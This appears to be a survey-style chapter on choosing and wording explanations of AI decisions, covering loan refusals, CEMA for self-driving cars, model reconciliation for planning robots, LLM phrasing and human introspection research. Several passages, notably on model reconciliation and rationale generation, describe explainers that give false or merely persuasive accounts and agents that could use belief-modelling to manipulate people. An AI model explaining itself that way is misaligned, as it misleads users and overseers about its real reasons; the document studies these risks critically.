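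The experiments support the direction of these effects more than the exact scores. They compared ratings of one cause across different versions of a story, whereas the loan calculation ranks two causes within one case. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people sample imagined situations this way. In later experiments, when the outcome depended partly on chance, people's judgements were no longer affected by how common an action was. This limits what the formula can predict about decisions that involve chance.

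### Choosing the background

Shapley values also depend on a comparison with other cases, through the background distribution. The table shows the earlier values, calculated with a uniform background, next to the values for the population described above.

| Input | Uniform background | Realistic background |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | −0.234 | −0.484 |
| Low income | −0.318 | −0.109 |
| Clean history | +0.182 | +0.181 |
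| Long employment | +0.057 | +0.131 |

The ranking of income and debt reverses between the two columns, although the rule and the applicant are the same in both. In the realistic population, nine applicants in ten have low debt, so learning that this one has high debt lowers the chance of approval a lot. Learning that they have a low income changes it less, because the bank would have expected that. The background distribution affects the ranking much as people's sense of what is normal affects which causes they mention.

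The similarity is limited because people consider both what is common and what is allowed, while a background distribution taken from the bank's records reflects only what is common. Shapley values also don't reproduce people's preference for ordinary causes when either cause alone would be enough. With Dora's history and employment held fixed, her high income and her low debt both get a Shapley value of +0.04, while the formula gives them 0.2 and 0.9, respectively.

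Lenders in the United States already have to choose a comparison group when they give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, accepts two such groups for lenders that use credit scores. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may give the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

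Suppose our applicant applies to a lender that awards points, and gets 10 for income and 0 for debt.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Debt | 0 | 18 | 10 |

The applicant falls 18 points short on debt and 5 on income when compared with all applicants, but 10 on debt and 20 on income when compared with people who just passed. Two lenders with identical scoring systems could therefore list different main reasons, and both would comply. People who just passed seem the better comparison for this applicant, who wants to know why they did not pass.

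### CEMA

Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems (CEMA) is a program that selects causes by simulating alternatives. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues built it to explain the decisions of a simulated self-driving car (*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2023). It needs a model that can predict how traffic might develop, but it doesn't need a causal graph.

CEMA follows a theory by the psychologists Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, who propose that people imagine many alternatives close to what happened and pick the causes that correlate best with the outcome. To apply this to the loan refusal, we draw imagined applicants from the realistic population, again with history and employment fixed. Refusal has a correlation of 0.88 with high debt and 0.15 with low income, so debt is again the cause to mention. Approval has the same correlations with low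 debt and high income, so the theory also gives the same answer as Icard and colleagues for Dora.

Suppose the car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front and slows down, and a passenger asks why.

1. CEMA rewinds the simulation to a point before the lane change.
2. It runs the traffic forward 100 times. The other vehicles behave differently from run to run, and the car changes lanes in some runs and not in others.
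3. To find the car's purpose, it compares the runs with and without the lane change on travel time, collisions and other things the car's planner cares about. The largest difference is in travel time.
4. To find what the other vehicles contributed, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from their behaviour, such as "slower than us" or "decelerating". The features with the largest weights become the causes.

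CEMA first replies that changing lanes will shorten the journey. If the passenger asks why, it adds that the other vehicle will be slower than the car. If they ask why again, it explains that the other vehicle will slow down and turn right.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four traffic scenarios and found that the causes it selected agreed with experts' explanations. When they raised the number of vehicles to 20 in one test, CEMA had 180 features to choose from and still found the important ones.

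They also made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour less accurate, by moving them towards treating every possibility as equally likely, and the weights hardly changed. That is reassuring for a system with imperfect predictions, but it also means that the sense of what is normal, which reversed the ranking for the loan, had little effect in these scenarios. The tests therefore don't show whether CEMA would change its answer in the cases where people would change theirs.

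CEMA can select causes only from features its designers have defined. It relies on correlations, so it can also present a feature as a cause when that feature merely accompanies one. Gyevnar and colleagues translated the passengers' questions into code by hand, so the tests did not cover interpreting questions in ordinary English.

In the user study, 54 people watched videos of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated explanations from 1 to 5. For each scenario, they saw ten drawn at random from a pool of five by CEMA and the 25 best human ones. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3, and the human ones averaged 0.16 lower, which was not significant. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled as such, their advantage was 0.22, which was significant. This is a good result against the best-rated explanations from a group of laypeople,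 but the ratings do not measure whether anyone understood the car better.

The effect on trust is less clear. Half the participants rated their trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and half rated it afterwards. The second group gave slightly higher scores, but most of the explanations they had seen came from people. Participants who liked CEMA's explanations also trusted the cars more, which could be because the explanations persuaded them or because people who already trust such cars are easier to please. Trust remained low overall, and several participants said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously.

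### What selection can hide

An explanation that suits one applicant can hide something an auditor needs. Suppose each of the bank's refusal letters gives only the cause that scores highest on Icard and colleagues' formula. Out of 1,000 applicants from the realistic population, the bank refuses 720. Of these, 500 have a bad history, and a high income would not have helped them. The other 220 have a clean history and low income, and the bank would have approved them all if their income had been high.

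| Refused applicants with clean history and low income | Number | What would have been enough for approval | Cause in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, short employment | 180 | High income or long employment | Short employment (0.90, against 0.60 for income) |
| High debt, long employment | 20 | High income or low debt | High debt (0.98, against 0.28 for income) |
| High debt, short employment | 20 | High income | Low income |

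Low income made the difference in 220 refusals, but only 20 letters mention it. Every letter is true, but the formula leaves income out of most of these letters because it affects so many people. An auditor who relied on them would badly underestimate how often low income leads to a refusal.

American rules let lenders be selective, but the CFPB does not let them leave out any principal reason. A lender could not omit a principal reason such as low income merely because it is common. But the lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

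The applicant could also ask for more causes. CEMA ranks all the causes it finds, so when a passenger asks for another reason, it can give the next one. It can also answer questions such as what the car would have done if another vehicle had gone straight on. A bank could do the same by storing every cause and choosing only which to mention first.

Follow-up questions help only people who suspect that there is more to know. The psychologist Vrantsidis, who has worked with Lombrozo on people's preference for simple explanations, told Neuroscience News that considering absent or unmentioned causes can reduce errors from oversimplifying. The bank could prompt applicants to consider other causes by writing, "The main reason was your high debt. There was one other reason, which we can send you." An auditor should not have to depend on such prompts and needs access to the stored causes or the rule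 itself to check what a high income would have changed across all 1,000 applications.

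## Fitting the explanation to what the listener already believes

An explainer can choose a true and important cause and still give an unhelpful answer. If the bank tells the refused applicant that their debt is high, they learn nothing, because they know what they owe. They may not know that the bank counts long employment only when debt is low. To choose which fact to mention, the bank needs some idea of what the applicant already believes.

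### Rules of conversation

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described four *maxims* that people expect each other to follow in conversation.

- *Quality*: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- *Quantity*: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

In his *conversational model* of explanation, Denis Hilton applied these maxims to the stage after diagnosis, when the explainer decides what to tell the listener. "Your debt is high" breaks the maxim of quantity if the applicant already knows it and needs to hear about the rule. "Your payment history is clean" is true but breaks the maxim of relation, because it has nothing to do with why the bank refused.

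Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested the model in 1993. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. They tended to mention whatever the listener did not know.

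### One cause, two listeners

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of explanation that depends on the listener, along with their definition of an actual cause. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener still considers possible. In a slightly simplified version of their definition, a fact explains an outcome to that listener if it meets four conditions.

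1. The outcome occurs in every situation the listener considers possible, so they accept that it happened.
2. In every one of those situations where the fact is true, it is a cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the fact would do.
4. The fact is true in some of those situations and false in others, so hearing it tells the listener something.

Suppose two bank employees, Nadia and Omar, both know the loan rule and know that it refused the applicant. Nadia also knows that the applicant has a low income, and Omar knows that the applicant has high debt.

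| Listener | Situations still possible | "The debt is high" | "The income is low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 7 | Explains the refusal | Already known |
| Omar | 6 | Already known | Explains the refusal |

The debt is high in four of Nadia's seven situations, and it helps cause the refusal in all four. In the other three, the debt is low and the refusal is due to a bad history, short employment or both. Telling her about the debt therefore rules out three possibilities. Telling Omar the same thing doesn't help him, although the debt is just as much a cause of the refusal.

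A third employee, Priya, knows everything about the applicant except the debt. With low income, a clean history and long employment, the rule leads to refusal only if debt is high, so she could work out that it is. "The debt is high" therefore explains nothing to her under Halpern and Pearl's definition, which assumes that listeners have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Real listeners often haven't, and if Priya hasn't worked out the debt, she would probably find the sentence helpful.

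The applicant, by contrast, knows all four inputs but not the rule. For such cases, Halpern and Pearl let an explanation include a statement about how causes work. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, someone asks why a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A listener who knows the dangers of asbestos needs to hear that he worked with it for years, while one who already knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer.

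### Model reconciliation

Nadia and Omar lacked facts but believed nothing false. When a listener does hold false beliefs, the explainer has to correct some of them. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) turned this into a search problem for planning agents.

A *planning model* states what is true at the start, what the goal is, and what actions are available. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. The agent plans with its own model, but a person watching judges the plan by what they believe about that model. If a plan with a lower total cost would work under their version, the agent seems to be making a mistake. *Model reconciliation* means correcting the person's beliefs that make the agent's plan look wrong.

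Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward. There are three routes:

- a short corridor of 20 metres, which fallen ceiling panels have blocked;
- a service tunnel of 30 metres, which has an open door but is flooded;
- a long corridor of 50 metres, which is clear.

The robot takes the long corridor. The nurse who sent it wrongly thinks that the short corridor is clear, the tunnel door is locked and the tunnel is dry. She is also wrong about seven things in another wing, which do not affect the delivery. The robot's model therefore differs from hers in ten ways. The robot could correct or ignore each difference, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible explanations.

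Let *H* be the robot's estimate of the nurse's model, *E* a set of corrections, and *H + E* her model after she has accepted them. The robot looks for the smallest *E* that satisfies

*cost of the robot's plan in H + E = cost of the cheapest plan in H + E*

The search goes as follows.

1. Find the cheapest plan in *H*. It uses the short corridor and costs 20, while the robot's plan costs 50, so the nurse needs an explanation.
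2. Try single corrections, starting with those that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the nurse expects. The blocked corridor is one of these.
3. Find the cheapest plan again with that correction made. The short corridor is now blocked and the nurse thinks the tunnel is locked, so the long corridor is cheapest and the search stops.
4. If no single correction had worked, try pairs, then sets of three, and so on.

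The robot can say, "The short corridor is blocked." Of the 1,024 sets of corrections, 384 would make the robot's plan optimal in the nurse's model, but only this one contains a single correction. The foil is every other plan at once, since no alternative is better in the nurse's corrected model.

Corrections can also be about what an agent can do. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking in the arm looks like a pointless extra step, and one correction about what moving requires is enough to justify it.

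### Minimal explanations and lasting ones

The answer about the short corridor is a *minimally complete explanation*, the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal given what the listener believes. It can stop justifying the plan when the listener learns more. If the nurse later finds out that the tunnel door is open, she will think the robot should have taken the tunnel, because nobody has told her about the flood.

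A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan optimal no matter which of the remaining differences the listener learns about later. For the nurse, the two corrections are that the short corridor is blocked and that the tunnel is flooded.

To find the explanation, the search starts from the robot's model and puts the nurse's errors back in. Putting back "the short corridor is clear" makes another plan better than the robot's, so the search can skip every combination that includes this error. The same is true of "the tunnel is dry". The robot's plan is still the best when the other eight errors are all put back, so the explanation corrects only the corridor and tunnel errors.

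Chakraborti and colleagues compare these with two simpler kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What the robot corrects | Corrections for the nurse | Is the long corridor then her cheapest plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Errors about actions in its own plan | 0 | No |
| Minimally complete | The fewest that make its plan cheapest | 1 | Yes, until she learns about the door |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest that keep its plan cheapest | 2 | Yes, whatever else she learns |
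| Model patch | Every difference | 10 | Yes |

The plan patch fails because the nurse is mistaken about the route the robot did not take, not about the long corridor.

A minimally complete explanation can also fail to correct a false belief that matters later. Suppose the loan applicant thinks that a clean history plus any one of high income, low debt or long employment is enough. The bank tells them that long employment counts only alongside low debt. The refusal now makes sense to them, but they still think that a clean history and low debt are enough. If they pay off the debt and then change jobs, the next refusal will surprise them.

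Chakraborti and colleagues see an advantage in leaving things out, as schools do when they teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. That is reasonable for a single delivery, but the monotonic version is safer for people who will act on the explanation, as the applicant will.

### What the search costs

Each step of the search must find an optimal plan in a new model, which can be slow. Chakraborti and colleagues measured how the time grew with the number of differences, using problems in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. These are the times for finding a minimally complete explanation in two of the problems.

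| Differences between the models | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 5 | 6 seconds | 109 seconds |
| 7 | 7 seconds | 600 seconds |
| 10 | 48 seconds | 6,850 seconds |

The last figure is nearly two hours. In other tests with ten differences, minimally complete explanations took 12 to 127 seconds and contained one to three corrections, while monotonic explanations took 5 to 63 minutes and contained one to five. Skipping combinations that could not work greatly reduced the search, and in one set of problems the monotonic search examined only 32 to 128 of the 1,024 models.

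Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the full check that a plan is optimal with three quicker tests. In two delivery problems this cut the time by more than half, but it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed at least five, so the listener could still have found a better plan. In most of the other problems it saved little or no time.

### The first tests with people

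The 2017 experiments involved no human listeners. In a 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues ran two small studies about a rescue robot in a damaged building.

In the first, 22 people played the robot. They saw a route on the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated one to show that the route was right. The 12 who weren't told to be brief mostly corrected every difference. The other ten, who had to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can find such explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them when they aren't asked to be brief. The maps had few differences, which made full correction easy.

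Some participants added reasons of their own, such as the disadvantages of an alternative route. Others left out corrections that the teammate could work out. For example, if a robot has already driven through a corridor that the teammate thought was blocked, the teammate can tell that it was clear without being told.

In the second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged the routes correctly. They also usually noticed when a plan patch showed only that a route would work, not that it was the best. Chakraborti and colleagues did not report how well people judged the same routes without explanations, so the study shows that people can use map corrections but not how much the corrections help.

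A robot can sometimes avoid explaining by following the route that people expect, but on these maps doing so greatly increased the route's cost. Routes that needed no correction had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

### Explaining that no plan exists

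*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends reconciliation to cases where a person expects a plan but the agent has none. It does this for hybrid problems, which combine separate steps with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge.

In the main example, a warehouse robot starts with 10 units of charge and has to carry a box across a grid of cells. Crossing a cell normally uses 2 units, but cells with spilled oil use 4. The person doesn't know about the oil or some of the obstacles. The method takes the routes the person might expect and refutes them one by one.

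1. If the route includes a move that is impossible on the robot's map, report the first such move and drop every route that uses it.
2. If the battery would run out even by the person's own figures, discard the route. The person would not expect it to work either.
3. Otherwise, find a smallest set of conditions on the robot's side that cannot all hold together. This points to a stretch of the route, such as two oily cells before the charging station. Then drop every other route that contains that stretch.

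Refuting one route took about 0.2 seconds on average, which is fast enough to answer "Why not go this way?" Refuting all 98,862 candidate routes of up to 15 steps in one warehouse problem took more than three and a half hours. The result listed three impossible moves and 41,513 impassable stretches, far more than anyone could read. Telling the person that oily cells use twice as much charge would presumably account for most of these stretches, but the method does not yet correct beliefs about such rates.

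### When the robot misjudges the listener

All of these methods start from an estimate of the listener's model, and the 2017 algorithm treats that estimate as exact. It was exact in the 2018 studies because the researchers had given participants their maps, but a hospital robot would have to guess. If the nurse already knows about the blocked corridor and thinks the tunnel is open and dry, she learns nothing from "The short corridor is blocked", and her real question remains unanswered.

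Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, describe several ways to relax this assumption. The explainer can keep a set of possible models and look for corrections that work for all of them. For the nurse, mentioning both the blockage and the flood would cover either version of her beliefs. The explainer can also infer the listener's model from the foil, since someone who asks "Why not the tunnel?" evidently thinks the robot could have used it. A third approach uses no explicit model and learns from people's reactions which information makes a step seem sensible to them.

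The third approach learns what satisfies people, so it might learn to give false explanations. The original 2017 search avoids this risk by requiring every correction to agree with the agent's own model, so the agent cannot say anything that contradicts that model. The 2020 survey reports work showing that the search can also produce false explanations once a designer drops this restriction. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, warn more generally that an agent that can model people's beliefs can also use that ability to manipulate them.

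The 2017 algorithm also assumes that the listener plans as well as the agent. After hearing about the blocked corridor, the nurse has to compare the remaining routes herself, which is easy with three routes but hard with thousands. In the 2018 study, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map, which is some evidence that the assumption fails. The scoring may have encouraged this, since the penalty for an explanation was much smaller than the penalty for a mistake. But Chakraborti and colleagues also attribute it to the effort of checking a route, because people are not perfect planners.

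A listener like that needs new facts and help with the reasoning. According to the 2020 survey, explainers can help by working through the alternative the listener has in mind and showing where it fails, or by using a simplified model that leaves out irrelevant detail. The robot might tell the nurse, "The short corridor is blocked and the tunnel is flooded, so the long corridor is the only way through." She could deduce the last clause herself, but hearing it saves her the work.

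### Explanation as a dialogue

In a conversation, the explainer does not have to guess everything at the start. Madumal and colleagues, who also built the causal explainer for StarCraft II, studied 398 explanation dialogues, some between people and some between people and software. They derived a *protocol* from these, a set of rules for who can do what next.

Typically the explainee asks a question and the explainer answers it. The explainee can then accept the answer, ask a follow-up question or dispute the answer. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation. Either side can concede or reply, and the two can then return to the original question. The explainer can also ask a question to clarify what the explainee wants to know. Madumal and colleagues compared this protocol with 101 new dialogues between 14 people and a software agent, and found that it matched them closely.

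The protocol determines what kind of contribution can come next but not its content. Model reconciliation can supply the content if the robot keeps its estimate of the listener's model up to date. After telling the nurse about the blocked corridor, the robot adds this fact to her model. Suppose she replies that the tunnel door is open and asks why the robot did not go that way. Her question shows that she knows about the door and thinks the tunnel is dry. Two of the ten differences are now gone, which leaves 256 possible sets of corrections, and the robot again needs to make only one correction, that the tunnel is flooded. Mentioning the blocked corridor again would break Grice's maxim of quantity.

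Explainers also need a record of why they said something. In the late 1980s, Johanna Moore and William Swartout, the designer of XPLAIN, built an expert system that stored the plan behind each of its explanations, including what it had assumed about the user. If the user did not understand, the system could check the plan for an assumption that might have been wrong and try another approach.

The nurse's "OK" is weak evidence that she has understood the correction, since she may have misheard which corridor the robot meant. The robot could check by asking which route she now expects it to take.

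### Letting a language model choose the words

The methods above produce lists of facts, which somebody still has to put into sentences. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM only for the wording. The content comes from an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions.

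Their robot worked with a person to inspect trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. The robot left any case it was unsure about for the person to check. The researchers recorded 18 runs and stored how long each one took, how many inspections it needed and how often the robot was unsure. They called a value typical if it fell within the narrowest range containing at least 68% of the runs. They then used the ontology to compare the runs in pairs, 153 in all, and gave each comparison to the LLM with instructions to shorten and simplify it without changing its meaning.

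At the most detailed setting, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132. At 150 words a minute, reading the text aloud would take less than one minute instead of about 12. A standard readability score improved from 48 to 85. When asked to shorten its text further, the LLM cut it by about half. One comparison, however, came out as 941 words of bullet points and scored far worse for readability than the original.

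It is harder to tell whether the LLM kept to the facts. An LLM can add things that sound natural in context. If the bank gives it the facts "low income" and "high debt", it might write, "Your income and debt suggest that you would struggle to repay." That claim did not come from the bank's program. The LLM can also change the meaning by leaving out a fact, such as that either high income or low debt would have been enough.

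Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues checked for changes in meaning by counting the words in both texts, leaving out common ones such as "and", and measuring how similar the counts were. Average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure cannot detect some serious errors, such as swapped values. "The first run cost 0 and the second cost 3" would get the same score as "The first run cost 3 and the second cost 0" because both contain the same words. The researchers also looked through the explanations for major surprises, but they ran no user study.

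A stricter check would split the LLM's text into separate claims and look each one up in the ontology. Any claim without a match is unsupported. Checking the ontology's facts against the text would also find those the LLM left out, which matters most for facts the explainer had selected as essential. If another LLM splits the text, it can make mistakes too, so a person would still need to check a sample. For a refusal letter, the bank could avoid most of the problem by having an ordinary program insert the reasons and figures into a fixed template, and using the LLM only for the surrounding sentences.

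## How far human explanation is a standard for machines

Many of the methods described so far copy part of how people explain. CEMA picks causes the way people seem to, and Winikoff's agents give the kinds of reasons that Malle found in everyday talk.

1. Explanations of AI decisions are for people.
2. People apply to machines the concepts they apply to each other.
3. So machines should explain their decisions as people do.

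Miller takes the second premise from the roboticist Maartje de Graaf and from Malle. They argue that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the kind of explanation they get for human behaviour. Miller's own conclusion is milder than the third line, because he calls human explanation a useful starting point, which leaves designers free to depart from it.

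The first premise is true of a refusal letter, but different people need different explanations. A refused applicant wants one or two causes, while an auditor checking 1,000 refusals needs all the causes. A developer may want a table of rewards that no layperson would read. Miller's survey is about everyday explanation, so it gives little guidance on what to tell auditors and developers.

There is good evidence for the second premise, at least for cars. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 people explained what a car did in 14 traffic scenarios, and another 382 rated explanations. The raters thought explanations that cited a purpose were significantly better than counterfactual ones. How purposeful an explanation seemed was also the best predictor of how good and trustworthy they found it. Whether a person or a computer was driving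 made no difference to these judgements. However, driving is a task people do themselves, and a self-driving car has a destination, so people may be less ready to see a purpose in a credit score.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises establish what people expect to hear, and a false explanation can meet that expectation. The argument also depends on the assumption that people's explanations are good, which includes being right about the causes. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1970s.

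### Do people know why they decided?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe posing as market researchers in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

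In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

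Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. If so, people outside the experiment should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and judge her on four qualities. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then reported how each detail had affected their judgements, and outsiders who had not read the file guessed what the effects would be. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

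| Judgement | Participants' reports against the real effects | Participants' reports against outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, because it is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgements, both groups made very similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Mayne and colleagues applied a similar standard when they replaced a language model's explanations with another model's.

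These studies compare groups, so they rarely prove that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to do that. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

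Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they claimed in later interviews to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They detected swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Their explanations of choices they had not made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had not chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally picked, such as by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

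Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*, and it occurs with jams and teas as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### What the critics say

Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In other studies, the hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, so participants could have been right that something else mattered more. This last objection is weaker for the stockings, because the pairs were identical and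 could not differ in quality.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision process and not part of it, so failing to report it is not evidence about whether people can observe their own thinking. This may defend introspection, but it is little help in explaining decisions. Somebody who asks why a loan officer refused them wants to know what caused the refusal, including causes the officer never thought about.

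For choice blindness, the main worry is that people notice the swap but are too polite or embarrassed to mention it. The lead researcher, Petter Johansson, told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled this out. Later evidence is mixed:

- *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. So part of their silence depends on whom they are talking to.
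- Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, report evidence from behaviour and from the size of people's pupils that some swaps register without being reported.
- Vogel found in a thesis that people still missed false feedback when told to look for it, which politeness cannot explain.

People can also do better with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but had an expert interviewer first help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected the swap in 80% of those cases.

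The strongest evidence in people's favour comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists whom the researchers asked to predict the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

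These reports also pass Nisbett and Wilson's own test, because they were more accurate than outside observers' judgments. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer for accuracy, but the observers' correlations were still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Many people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded.

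The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute for the participants and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that nobody would think to look for. A loan officer could therefore probably say truthfully that she gave more weight to debt than to income. She would be much less likely to know that an application had looked weak because it came just after a strong one, or that the applicant's surname had put her off. A refused applicant would most want to uncover these hidden causes, so human explanations are a poor standard of faithfulness, even if their form is worth copying.

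### Talk of beliefs and desires

Another objection is that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires misdescribe systems that have neither. Suppose the bank writes, "Our system thought you would struggle to repay," when the loan rule does not estimate anyone's ability to repay. The applicant might send proof that they have always managed on a low income, but the rule has no input for it.

The objection is much weaker for Winikoff's coffee agent, because "it believed that Ann was out" literally describes the stored data that the agent used.

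Language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning are harder cases. Dennett described the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, an explainer may say that a game-playing agent wants to eat ghosts, but only if that description predicts what the agent will do. For example, the agent should chase a ghost that it can safely eat even when a dot is closer.

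An explainer that cites the agent's belief about where the ghost is makes the stronger claim that this belief was a cause of the move. To check it, researchers could change only the ghost's position in the agent's input. If the agent makes the same move wherever the ghost is, the explanation is wrong. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack had some support of this general kind, from the agents' actions as well as their writing. Without such evidence, it is safer to describe what the system did and which inputs made a difference.

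### Explanations tuned for acceptance

Copying the way people explain can also reward persuasion. The clearest case is *rationale generation*, which Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues describe in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). They developed it for an agent that plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river.

1. People play the game and explain their moves in their own words.
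2. A neural network learns to translate a game situation and a move into the kind of comment a player would make.
3. A separate agent, trained by reinforcement learning, plays the game, and the network comments on its moves in the first person.

The network might generate the rationale "I moved left to avoid the truck." A human player might have said the same after making that move, but the agent may have moved left for a different reason. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge this and do not claim that the rationales reveal how the agent decides. In their user studies, people rated the rationales on qualities such as how human-like and understandable they were, and how much confidence they gave in the agent, none of which depends on whether the rationale is true.

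If two agents have learned to play differently but make the same move in the same situation, the network gives both the same rationale, because its input is the same. The rationale therefore cannot show how the agents differ, however good the training data are. The training data consist of people's own accounts of their moves, which may leave out influences that the players did not notice.

This does little harm in a game, where quick and friendly comments may be all people want. The same method would be dangerous at a bank, because a network trained on loan officers' letters would probably attribute a refusal to income and debt whether or not they were the real causes. Nisbett and Wilson similarly think that people's explanations of their own behavior are correct only when a plausible cause happens to be the real one.

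The problem gets worse if designers use ratings to improve the explainer. If people prefer confident explanations that cite familiar reasons, the explainer will learn to give such explanations whether or not they are true. Designers can still use ratings to choose between two wordings of the same facts, as long as the ratings don't determine which facts are included.

### Should machines have to explain better than people?

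John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that if people often cannot say what caused their decisions, it may be unfair to demand this of machines. They suspect that we expect too much of algorithms because we overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. When a judge or an official justifies a decision, we accept an account in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, and do not ask how their brain produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions should be explained at the same level. They warn that some proposed regulations could set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

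One reply is that machines can be rerun. A bank can give its program the same application with a different surname, but it cannot do this with a loan officer, who would remember the file. Researchers can send matched applications to many officers and may find a bias across the group, but this does not establish why a particular officer refused a particular applicant.

People can also inspect machines. The bank can read its loan rule and confirm that it has no input for surnames, but nobody can inspect a loan officer's reasoning directly. This argument is weaker for large neural networks, which nobody can read the way the bank reads its loan rule.

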